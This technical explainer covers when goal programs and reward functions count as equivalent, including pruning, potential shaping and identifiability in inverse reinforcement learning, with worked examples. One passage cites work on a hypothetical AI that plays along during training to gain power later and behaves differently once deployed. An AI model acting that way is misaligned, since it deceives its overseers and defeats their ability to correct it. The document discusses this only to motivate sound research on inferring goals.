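# Goal programs that produce the same behaviour: canonical forms, pruning, and when equivalent goals must be kept apart

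## Background: goals written as programs, and three ways for two of them to be the same

A goal program is a program, formula or machine that assigns a score or a verdict to what an agent does. For example, "get to the exit quickly" becomes a goal program when someone writes it in a form that a computer can run on a record of the agent's movements to return a number, or a yes or no. Researchers use goal programs to set tasks for artificial agents, and to work out what a person or machine is trying to achieve by watching what it does.

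Both uses face the problem that any language rich enough for interesting goals can express the same goal in many ways. Some apparent duplicates differ only in wording, while others are different goals that produce the same behaviour in every recorded situation but might produce different behaviour elsewhere. Someone searching through candidate goals wants to merge those that differ only in wording, since they waste an enormous amount of work, and to keep at least some of the different goals apart. This requires an exact definition of "the same goal", and there is more than one reasonable definition.

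### Goal programs and grammars

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, give a good idea of how much a goal program can hold. They built a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, asked people to invent single-player games for it, and collected 98. Then they translated each game by hand from English into a small formal language. A program in that language has one part that describes how to play and another that turns what the player did into points. A computer runs the program on the sequence of states and actions from a play session and gets a score. A ball-throwing game scores only when the player completes a throw of the right kind, so the program has to follow several moments in order instead of judging a single one. (The translation probably loses something of what the players meant, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge.)

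The grammar is the set of rules that define which goal programs one can write. It has basic pieces, such as "the agent holds a ball", and ways of joining them, such as "and" or "until". Joined pieces can be joined again, so a few rules yield infinitely many programs. This suits human goals, which reuse parts heavily. In the 98 games, the five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, though half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. To get those counts, Davidson and colleagues treated "holds a block" and "holds a ball" as the same structure. Treating them as equivalent makes sense for counting how often people use each structure, but not for telling a player what to pick up.

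Joining goals also produces duplicates. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), which argues that human goals are built from sub-goals, gives the example of cooking, where the cook has to get the ingredients but can get them in any order. In a grammar with "and", the goal of getting rice and onions can be written as "get rice and get onions" or "get onions and get rice", or in any number of longer ways that repeat "get rice".

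### States, actions and rewards

Much of the theory concerns a simple kind of goal program, the reward function, in a simple model of the world, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s'. The transition function, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given s and a. The reward function R(s,a,s') assigns a number to each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance.

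Rewards arrive over time, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, settles what delay costs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the return of a path as the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step that came before it:

R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

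An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of delay with γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Murphy also explains that discounting by γ makes the agent behave as if there were a probability of 1 − γ that everything ends at the next step.

A world with two routes is small enough to check by hand. There are three states, A, B and an exit T where everything stops. From A, the action "short" leads to T with reward 8. The action "long" leads to B with reward 0, and from B the agent goes on to T with reward 10. All other rewards are 0. At γ = 0.9 the values at A are

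- short: 8
- long: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

so the long route wins. On Murphy's reading, there is one chance in ten that the world ends while the agent is still at B, and nine-tenths of 10 beats a certain 8.

### Why list candidate goals at all

Suppose someone watches this agent go from A to B to T without knowing the rewards, and wants to know why it took that path. The obvious first step is to list possible goals and check which ones fit.

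Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, did this for an imagined future AI system called Agent-3. The list includes the goals in its written specification, the goals its developers intended, a distorted version of either, reward itself, and proxies that went along with reward during training. It ends with a catch-all for everything else. Kokotajlo then allows for mixtures: weighted compromises between goals, and "if-else" compromises in which the system pursues one goal in some contexts and another goal in the rest. The catch-all is honest, but it is hard to test, because "something else" predicts no particular action. A grammar is one way to fill it in. It turns out specific candidates mechanically, mixtures included, and nobody has to think of each one beforehand. (The right goal can still be missing, if the grammar has no way to express it.)

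The worry behind such lists is that behaviour during training can be a poor guide to the goal. A post on the Alignment Forum, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three sorts of AI system: one that wants reward or continued influence for its own sake, one that plays along to gain power later, and one with a collection of habits that worked in training. The post argues that all three act alike in training but could act very differently in deployment. The argument is based on how selection works rather than on an experiment, but it shows why a researcher might want to keep all three candidates on the list even when they fit the record equally well.

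A program that scores behaviour does not by itself predict behaviour, so to test a candidate, the researcher has to compute what an agent with that goal would do and compare the result with what the agent did. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes older methods as doing this over a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. It uses open-ended Python programs instead, and tests each one by running a robot planner. With open-ended programs, every duplicate in the list requires another round of planning that gives a result the researcher already has. Researchers are therefore interested in pruning, which means discarding a candidate when an equivalent one is already on the list. Duplicates also distort the probabilities that a search assigns to goals, because a goal that can be written as many different programs gets counted many times.

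### The same output

Functional equivalence, the strictest useful notion, means that two programs give the same output on every possible input. Observational equivalence is weaker and requires the same output only on the inputs recorded so far. *EcoSearch* (2024), a paper on searching for programs that fit input-output examples, gives the standard formal definition. For examples (x₁,y₁), …, (xₙ,yₙ), programs p and p' are observationally equivalent if p(xᵢ) = p'(xᵢ) for every i. This definition doesn't use the desired outputs yᵢ, so two observationally equivalent programs can both be wrong.

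Kudasov (2026), in *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization*, gives the example of a user who wants a formula that turns 2 into 4, 3 into 9 and 4 into 16. Both x·x and x·(x·1) do this, and they are functionally equivalent because they agree on all other numbers too. If the language also has subtraction, x·x + (x−2)(x−3)(x−4) fits the three examples as well, but at x = 5 it gives 31 instead of 25. It is observationally equivalent to x·x on the three examples, but not functionally equivalent.

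The same thing happens with goals. Suppose an agent runs through a game level that ends in a wall, and a goal program evaluates the agent's situation using two basic facts, or atoms: c, "touches the coin", and w, "is at the end wall". The grammar builds formulas from these atoms with NOT, AND and OR, and a formula's size is its number of symbols, not counting brackets. How many formulas are there up to size 4?

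The two atoms are the only formulas of size 1, and putting NOT in front of each gives the two formulas of size 2. A formula of size 3 is either NOT in front of a size-2 formula (2 ways) or AND or OR between two atoms (2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways), which makes 10. A formula of size 4 is either NOT in front of a size-3 formula (10 ways) or AND or OR between a size-1 and a size-2 formula, in either order (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways), which makes 26. In total, there are 40 formulas of size 4 or less.

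Many of these are the same function. A function of c and w is determined by its value in four cases: both true, only c true, only w true, and neither true. If we go through them in order of size and keep only the functions that have not appeared before, we get the following.

| Size | Formulas | New functions | Number new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | c; w | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | NOT c; NOT w | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | c AND w; c OR w | 2 |
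| 4 | 26 | NOT (c AND w); NOT (c OR w); c AND NOT w; w AND NOT c; c OR NOT w; w OR NOT c; always true; always false | 8 |
| Total | 40 | | 14 |

Four cases with two possible verdicts each allow 16 functions. The list covers 14 of them, and the other two, "exactly one of the two holds" and "both or neither", need longer formulas. Merging functionally equivalent formulas therefore shortens the list from 40 to 14 and loses nothing, because the merged formulas give the same verdict in every possible situation.

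Now suppose the coin lies at the end wall in every recorded level, so c and w are always both true or both false. Only two of the four cases occur, and each can get one of two verdicts, so there are four possible patterns of verdicts.

| Verdicts on the record | Functions that give them | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| True exactly when both hold | c; w; c AND w; c OR w | 12 |
| True exactly when neither holds | NOT c; NOT w; NOT (c AND w); NOT (c OR w) | 12 |
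| Always true | always true; c OR NOT w; w OR NOT c | 8 |
| Always false | always false; c AND NOT w; w AND NOT c | 8 |

Observational equivalence reduces the 14 functions to 4, but this time the merging is risky, because "touch the coin" and "get to the wall" are different goals and they are in the same row. Separating the four functions in that row would take two new situations, one where the agent touches a coin away from the wall and one where it stands at the wall with no coin. The goal c gives yes in the first and no in the second, w gives no and then yes, c AND w gives no in both, and c OR w gives yes in both.

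The gap between the number of program texts and the number of distinct behaviours widens quickly as programs get larger. In Kudasov's arithmetic language, the several thousand formulas nested three levels deep produce only a few dozen distinct behaviours on the example inputs. Kudasov points out that a user who wants any formula that fits the examples needs only one representative per behaviour, and the rest are overhead. But one representative per behaviour is not enough for a researcher who wants to know what an agent will do when the coin moves.

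### The same behaviour

In all of this, someone supplies the correct answers, as a spreadsheet user does by giving the outputs a formula should produce. An observer of an agent, however, usually sees its actions and not its rewards. In the two-route world, the observer's record is "A, long, B, then T", without the rewards of 0 and 10. The observer can check whether a candidate goal would have led to those actions.

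Two goals are behaviourally equivalent if they lead the agent to the same policy in a stated environment, under a stated model of how it chooses. For example, doubling every reward in the two-route world makes the routes worth 16 and 18, and an optimal agent still takes the long one.

Behavioural equivalence and observational equivalence do not imply each other. The doubled rewards produce the same behaviour as the originals, but they differ on the recorded step from B to T (20 against 10), so the two reward functions are not observationally equivalent. Conversely, raising the reward for the short route from 8 to 9.5, with the long route unchanged, does not affect any recorded step. The old and new reward functions are therefore observationally equivalent, but an optimal agent with the new rewards takes the short route instead of the long one. Functionally equivalent reward functions agree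 on every possible step, so they also agree on the record, and an agent that responds only to the rewards will behave the same under either.

Whether two reward functions are equivalent also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Skalse and colleagues consider both optimal agents and noisy ones, including the Boltzmann-rational agent. This agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), so it picks the best action more reliably when β is larger. If the reward for the short route is lowered from 8 to 5, an optimal agent still takes the long route, so the two reward functions are equivalent for optimal agents. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the short route about 27% of the time when the reward is 8 and about 2% of the time when it is 5. An observer who watched this agent for long enough could tell the two reward functions apart by how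 often it mistakenly took the short route.

It is worth working out how little the optimal agent gives away. Call the reward for the short route x, the reward from A to B y, and the reward from B to T z. The choice of the long route tells the observer that

x ≤ y + 0.9z

and that is all. One inequality constrains three unknown numbers. The true values 8, 0 and 10 satisfy it, and so do 1, 5 and 0, which describe an agent that likes B and does not care about the exit. Three zeros satisfy it too, since an agent that wants nothing has no reason to avoid the long route.

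The Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour reveals more. It takes the long route e^(β(y + 0.9z − x)) times as often as the short one, so an observer who knows β can work out the exact gap in value, which is 1 here. Infinitely many combinations of x, y and z still fit that gap. An observer who does not know β learns only the gap multiplied by β, and so cannot tell a strong preference with noisy choices from a weaker one with more consistent choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on inferring travellers' preferences from their routes, makes the same point about rescaling reward and noise together. It adds that choices reveal payoffs only relative to assumptions about the dynamics, the available options, the traveller's information and the noise.

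Cao, Cohen and Szpruch state in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that an observer cannot identify the reward function even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so collecting more such data does not help.

Skalse and colleagues offer a single definition that covers these notions. For any function f that computes something from a reward function, two reward functions are equivalent if f returns the same result for both. All the reward functions that share a result form an equivalence class. The equivalence is functional if f returns the complete table of rewards, observational if it returns the rewards on recorded steps, and behavioural if it returns the agent's policy.

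The framework also gives a condition under which ambiguity is harmless. Let f stand for what the data show and g for what someone wants to compute from the inferred goal. If all reward functions with the same f also have the same g, it makes no difference which of them the search returns. This condition holds for an observer who has seen the two-route agent's complete policy and only wants to copy it in the same world. It may well fail if g is the agent's behaviour in some other world.

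### Where the two strands of work come from

Questions about equivalent rewards first became pressing in reward design. People who train agents often add extra rewards as hints, and a badly chosen hint can teach the agent something else. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell asked which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. Their answer, now known as potential shaping, is to add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of states.

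Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Russell posed the problem in 1998. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell gave two motives for it in 2000, to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain a reward function for building capable agents. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified as a key issue that many rewards can explain the same policy, and proposed picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Later algorithms use other principles to pick one. Economists had meanwhile been studying a very similar problem, called dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with an early proof, in 2002, of how much about a person's payoffs cannot be determined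 from their choices.

Program synthesis has an older and mostly separate history. *Program Synthesis*, by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, defines it as automatically finding a program that does what a user wants, as expressed in a specification. Solar-Lezama's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018) traces the ambition of automating programming to Turing in 1945. According to *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (2023), Hennessy and Milner introduced the term "observational equivalence" in 1980 to give a meaning to concurrent programs. Synthesis researchers borrowed it for searches that build large programs out of small ones. MIT's *Lecture 3* credits this use to a 2013 paper by Albarghouthi, Gulwani and Kincaid, and mentions that a very similar algorithm was discovered independently. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) traces the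 underlying search technique to tools including Transit.

Systems that infer rewards as code combine the two strands. In *GRACE* (2025), language models generate reward programs from an expert's demonstrations, and an evolutionary search refines them. Such a search can produce duplicates from both sources, because the same program can be written in infinitely many ways and the expert's actions are consistent with infinitely many rewards.

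## Proofs for a fixed environment: which reward functions lead to the same behaviour

If the environment never changes, we can say exactly which reward functions are equivalent. Potential shaping leaves the agent's behaviour the same in every environment. When the environment is known, some other changes to the reward function do too, and how many depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

### Why shaping leaves the ranking of policies alone

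Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ gives every state a number, its potential. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … this adds the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. After n steps, this telescoping sum leaves only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If there are finitely many states, Φ has a largest and a smallest value, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, and the whole series sums to −Φ(s₀).

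Shaping adds the same number to every path from a given start. Because the agent has no control over where it starts, shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, however random the environment is. The ranking of policies and the gap in expected return between any two of them therefore stay the same. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) proves this for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the potential can differ from one step to the next, provided it is zero after the last.

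In the two-route world, let Φ(B) = 10 and let Φ be 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9 the rewards become

- A to T: 8 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 8
- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9
- B to T: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0

The long route is still worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9, and the short one is still worth 8, but the rewards now seem to describe a different goal. The original agent earned its reward by moving from B to the exit, while this one earns it by reaching B.

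The potential of the exit has to be zero, because the agent takes no later step on which the shaping could subtract it. Suppose Φ(T) = 20 and the other potentials are 0. The short route is then worth 8 + 18 = 26 and the long one 0.9 × (10 + 18) = 25.2, so the agent switches to the short route. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by defining the potential to be zero at terminal states. A time limit causes the same problem. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that a cut-off after n steps leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the total, and that term depends on the agent's state at the cut-off.

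The proof concerns how good each policy is, which an agent that is still learning may not know. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes a navigation task with lava in which the potential rises as the agent nears the goal. Halfway there, the best forward step earns a shaping reward of about 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5, because dying resets a negative potential to zero. Over a whole episode the shaping adds exactly 1 whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so the best policy is unaffected. An agent early in training that responds mostly to immediate rewards could still act differently with and without the shaping. The proof also requires Φ to stay fixed, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many current systems revise their extra rewards during training.

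Let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give another proof, substituting into the equation that defines Q to show that shaping turns Q(s,a) into Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in a state, so the ranking of those actions doesn't change. This holds for all policies, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

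### The converse

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent they had trained to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. The slides reduce this to a small undiscounted problem in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If a designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The pair totals 1, so an agent that repeats it forever collects more reward than one that finishes. If the designer instead adds the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back gives −4 and the pair totals −2, the same as with no added reward.

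Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping is the only kind of added reward that is always safe. Take any added reward F(s,a,s') that does not have the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s). *Robusta* (2021), which restates the theorem, gives the conclusion as follows: there are some dynamics and some original reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also always safe, but that isn't the addition of a fixed F.)

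A bonus that no potential function produces can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, adding 0.5 to the reward for the short route, and changing nothing else, does no harm in the two-route world, since 8.5 is still less than 9. If the step from B to the exit gave a reward of 9.2 instead of 10, however, the long route would be worth 8.28, and the bonus would switch the agent from the long route to the short one. The converse therefore rules out only a guarantee for all environments, as the proviso about further assumptions in the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* makes clear. Someone who knows the environment can make such assumptions and merge more reward functions than shaping alone would allow.

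### Changes that are harmless in one known environment

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change behaviour in a world that never ends, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every path. This is potential shaping with the same potential everywhere. In a world with an exit, the constant can change behaviour because it rewards or punishes delay. If the reward for each step in the two-route world is reduced by 2, the short route is worth 6 and the long one −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2, so the agent takes the short route.

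Successor redistribution changes how a reward depends on the next state while keeping its expected value the same for each state and action. Suppose a courier can send a parcel by a service that delivers it nine times in ten and loses it otherwise, and neither outcome has any further consequences. Here are three reward functions for the courier.

| Parcel arrives | Parcel gets lost | Expected reward for sending |
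|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 90 | 0.1 × 90 = 9 |

The courier in the top row wants the parcel to arrive, the one in the middle just likes sending parcels, and the one at the bottom hopes it gets lost. If all three maximise expected reward and the loss rate stays at one in ten, they will always make the same choice between sending the parcel and doing something else.

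The definition also allows any reward on steps that have probability zero. If no action leads from B to A, the reward for going from B to A can be a million without affecting any expected value. Skalse and colleagues distinguish these impossible steps from unreachable ones, which begin in states the agent can never get to but would be possible from there. For example, steps inside a locked room are unreachable if no path from the start leads into it. What the agent would do in the room still depends on the rewards there, so a complete policy, which covers every state, contains information about those rewards, while recorded paths contain none.

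Successor redistribution disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, as it does in much of the literature. Any reward R(s,a,s') can be put in this form by replacing it with its expected value for each s and a, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that this replacement is valid only for the transition function used to compute the expectation. It would give all three couriers the same reward function, even if the loss rate might change.

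### When two rewards rank all policies alike

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues left open the exact conditions under which two reward functions rank all policies alike. Skalse and Abate prove that, for given dynamics and a given discount factor, this happens exactly when some combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling turns one function into the other. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state.

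One direction is easy, since each of the three changes keeps the ranking. The other direction is easier to prove with the expected return written as a weighted sum. The weight of a step (s,a,s') is the sum of the probabilities that the policy takes that step at each moment, with later moments discounted as usual. The expected return is then the sum of each step's weight times its reward. In the two-route world, the long route has weight 1 on the step from A to B and 0.9 on the step from B to T, so its return is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The proof can therefore treat a policy as a list of weights and a reward function as the list of numbers that multiply them.

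A change to the reward doesn't alter the gaps between policies if it adds the same total under every policy's weights. Skalse and Abate show that only shaping and successor redistribution do this. Positive scaling is the only change that alters the gaps but keeps the order, because the ranking includes randomised policies.

To see why, add a third action at A called "side", which leads to T with reward 5. The three actions are now worth

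- long: 9
- short: 8
- side: 5

Raising the reward for the short route from 8 to 8.5 changes the ordering of policies, even though the three actions stay in the same order. A policy that takes the long route 80% of the time and the side route 20% of the time is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2. That is better than always taking the short route when its reward is 8, but worse when its reward is 8.5. To preserve the policy ordering, the gap between long and short and the gap between long and side must keep their ratio of 1 to 4. Economists similarly measure how much a person prefers one thing to another by asking about gambles.

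### What a noisy agent gives away

An observer sees only the policy that the agent follows, not a ranking of all policies. How much this policy narrows down the reward depends on how the reward determines it.

The Boltzmann-rational agent, also called a softmax agent, makes a mistake less often the more return it would lose. Another common model, the maximum causal entropy agent, maximises its expected return plus a weighted bonus for spreading its choices over many actions. The softmax agent values each action as though it would act perfectly afterwards, while the maximum-entropy agent allows for its own later randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who picks a slower direct train over a faster route with connections, because missing a connection would be a serious setback.

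For both agents, the complete policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. Skalse and colleagues proved this in 2022, extending a result by Cao and colleagues to rewards that depend on the next state. To infer the reward function from the policy, an observer has to know the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise level.

To prove the result for the softmax agent, let V(s) now be the value of the best action in s, and let A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how far action a falls short of the best one.

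1. As in the two-route world, an observer who knows β can work out the gaps in value from the ratios of the actions' probabilities. This gives A(s,a) for every action.
2. By definition, Q(s,a) is the expected reward plus γ times the expected V(s'). The expected reward is therefore A(s,a) + V(s) − γ × the expected V(s').
3. If two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy, they have the same A. Subtracting their expected rewards leaves only the V terms, and these are exactly what potential shaping with Φ = V₁ − V₂ would add to R₁.
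4. After that shaping, the two functions have the same expected reward for every state and action. Any difference that remains is successor redistribution.

In the original two-route world, every combination of rewards x (short route), y (A to B) and z (B to T) that fits the observed gap of 1 is a shaped version of the rewards 8, 0 and 10, with Φ(A) = 8 − x and Φ(B) = 10 − z. For example, an agent with x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0 likes going to B and is indifferent to the exit, but we could not tell it apart from the original agent even if we knew its mistakes perfectly.

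A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so a finite list of states describes them poorly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, for maximum-entropy agents with a fixed number of steps and rewards that depend on the state and the action. Two reward functions produce the same distribution of paths exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by changes on sets of steps that have probability zero. The second kind of difference has to be allowed because an arm hardly ever passes through one exact angle, so the reward at a single angle can be anything. The proof uses the same main argument as the one above, with the difference between two value functions as the potential.

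Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also treat rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed or distance from a wall. Some changes to the weights don't affect the agent's paths. These changes are the same whatever the true weights are, and one can compute them from the curvature of the optimal value. Someone pruning a list of candidates can therefore work out once which combinations of weights are redundant and apply the answer to the whole list.

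They also show that every equivalence class contains a rather empty goal, in which the reward for an action is the noise weight times the log of the probability that the agent takes it. In the two-route world with a noise weight of 1, the agent takes the long route about 73% of the time, so this reward is −0.31 for the long route, −1.31 for the short one and 0 for the step from B to the exit. The gap between the two routes is 1, as it should be. So a maximum-entropy agent's behaviour in a single environment also fits the goal of doing what it usually does, however purposeful the agent looks.

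### What an optimal agent gives away

An optimal agent makes no mistakes, and so provides no measure of how bad the other options are. The changes that an observer of such an agent cannot detect are the optimality-preserving transformations. The new reward R' is such a transformation of R if there is some function ψ of states for which

expected value of [R'(s,a,s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under R. In practice, this means that one can invent any value ψ(s) for each state, give the optimal actions whatever rewards make those values come true, and give every other action anything less.

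For example, let ψ(A) = 100, ψ(B) = −50 and ψ(T) = 0 in the two-route world. The step from B to the exit then has a reward of −50, and the step from A to B has a reward of 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145. The short route can have any reward below 100. The resulting agent is rewarded for going to B and penalised for exiting from there, but it takes the long route just like the original.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions share all their optimal policies exactly when they differ in this way. An observer can learn this much only if the agent takes every optimal action at least occasionally. An agent whose three rewards are all zero would then sometimes take the short route, and the observer could rule that goal out. If the agent breaks ties differently, for instance by always taking the first of several equally good actions, its policy doesn't determine which policies are optimal.

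The three-action example shows how much the assumed chooser matters. The table lists what an observer could conclude about the gaps in value at A. The true gaps are 1 (long over short) and 4 (long over side).

| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that remain undetected | Gaps that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of a softmax or maximum-entropy agent | shaping, successor redistribution | 1 and 4 |
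| Ranking of all policies | the same, and positive scaling | any positive pair in the ratio 1 to 4 |
| All optimal actions | optimality-preserving transformations | any positive pair |

In every environment that isn't trivially small, some reward functions have the same optimal policies but order the policies differently. Skalse and Abate expect the differences to be large in most cases, but they did not calculate how large. One exception is when every action is optimal in every state, because all policies are then equally good and the observer knows the whole ranking.

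Much of the advantage of watching the noisy agent comes from what the observer assumes. The observer works out the exact gaps from a precise formula for the noise, which no human demonstrator is likely to follow. Skalse and colleagues warn that a data source can seem more informative simply because the assumptions made about it are less realistic.

### Whether a data source is good enough for a use

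Ambiguity is harmless if reward functions that fit the same data also give the same result in use. Checking this means comparing two partitions, or ways of dividing all reward functions into classes. The first groups reward functions that fit the same data from the source, and the second groups those that give the same result in the intended use. The data source is good enough if each class in the first partition lies entirely inside one class in the second. This check gives a yes or no answer before anyone collects data or chooses an algorithm.

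Skalse and colleagues worked out the classes for many sources, assuming unlimited data. Some of these sources are not demonstrations. In a common method of training AI systems, for instance, people pick the better of two stretches of behaviour. The table includes two versions of this, one in which the judge always picks the stretch with the higher return and one in which the judge makes softmax errors.

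| Data source | What stays undetermined | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Value Q(s,a) of every action | successor redistribution | yes |
| Complete policy of a softmax agent | shaping, successor redistribution | yes |
| Recorded paths of a softmax agent | the same, and rewards on unreachable steps | only in states the agent can reach |
| Comparisons of stretches, with softmax errors | rewards on impossible steps | yes |
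| Comparisons of stretches, without errors | in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zero at zero | not always |

The last row shows, surprisingly, that a fallible judge can reveal more about the reward function than a flawless one. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain reward of 1 and a coin toss that gives either 0 or r. A flawless judge who compares outcomes ranks them 0, 1, r from worst to best, whether r is 1.5 or 3. But the coin toss has an expected reward of 0.75 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the certain reward is better in the first and the coin toss is better in the second. A judge who makes softmax errors confuses 1 with r less often when r is larger, so r can be inferred from the error rate.

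The partitions also show that further computation cannot restore lost information. The Q-function does not determine how rewards vary across next states, so nothing computed from it does either, including every policy in the table. An observer who needs to tell the three couriers apart can therefore rule out all demonstrations in that environment without analysing each kind.

Combining two sources can help if each separates rewards that the other merges, as action values and the returns of complete paths do. The return of a path depends on which next states occurred, so it can be used to detect redistribution. Shaping with zero potential at the start leaves those returns unchanged but changes the action values. Skalse and colleagues note, however, that most popular sources merge much the same rewards when they all come from one environment.

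### Why the ambiguity is "unproblematic" if nothing changes

If a reward function fits the complete policy of a softmax or maximum-entropy agent, it ranks all policies as the true reward function does, and so has the same optimal policies. An optimal agent's data are enough to find the optimal policies, but not the full ranking. Skalse and Abate call this ambiguity "unproblematic", provided that the agent chooses in the assumed way and the learned reward is used with the same dynamics and discount factor.

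On those terms the word is fair for someone who wants a machine to copy the courier, or to do the courier's job better, because any of the three reward functions gives the same result. It is less fair for someone who wants to know what the courier is after. Skalse and Abate separate these purposes because imitation can succeed with the wrong preferences, whereas understanding an agent requires getting its intentions right. A search that keeps one of these reward functions and discards the other two loses the distinction between wanting a parcel to arrive and hoping that it gets lost, which matters for understanding the courier. No observation will reveal the error while the service keeps losing one parcel in ten, but a change in that rate could make the three couriers choose differently.

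## Proofs for a changed environment: when equivalent rewards come apart

Potential shaping depends on the discount factor, and successor redistribution depends on the transition function, so an equivalence class built from them is specific to one environment. If the discount factor or transition function changes, reward functions that no observer could tell apart before may lead to different behaviour.

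### A different discount factor

Suppose the agent in the two-route world becomes less patient, and γ drops from 0.9 to 0.5. The table compares the original rewards for the short route, going to B, and leaving B with the same rewards shaped by Φ(B) = 10.

| Rewards | Short route | Long route at γ = 0.9 | Long route at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (8, 0, 10) | 8 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
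| Shaped (8, 9, 0) | 8 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 | 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 9 |

The agent with the original rewards switches to the short route, because its reward comes at the exit and is no longer worth the wait. The agent with the shaped rewards gets all its reward when it reaches B, so its patience makes no difference.

A much smaller drop can have the same effect. Shaping with a potential of X at B raises the reward for going to B by 0.9X and lowers the reward for leaving B by X, so the long route is worth

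10γ + (0.9 − γ)X

At γ = 0.9 the second term is zero for every X, so no observer can detect it. At γ = 0.89 it is 0.01X. If X = −100, the rewards are −90 for going to B and 110 for leaving. The long route is then worth 7.9, less than the short route's 8. Under the original rewards, the long route is worth 8.9.

Skalse and Abate prove that if potential shaping at one discount factor leaves the data unchanged, a reward learned from that data is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policies at any other discount factor. The result covers demonstrations by optimal, softmax and maximum-entropy agents. The only condition is that in at least one state, the agent's choice of action affects where it goes next. Otherwise the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so discounting has no effect on what it should do.

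### Different dynamics

In the original two-route world, the action "long" never leads from A straight to the exit, so the reward for that step can be anything. Suppose it is 100 instead of 0. Then the environment changes, and "long" leads straight to the exit half the time and to B the other half. With γ back at 0.9, "long" is worth

- original rewards: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5
- altered rewards: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 100 = 54.5
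- shaped rewards: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5

The short route is still worth 8 in all three cases. The original agent and the shaped one both switch to it, but the altered agent keeps choosing "long". Shaping doesn't change the agent's choice here because the shaping terms cancel along each path, regardless of the path's probability, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

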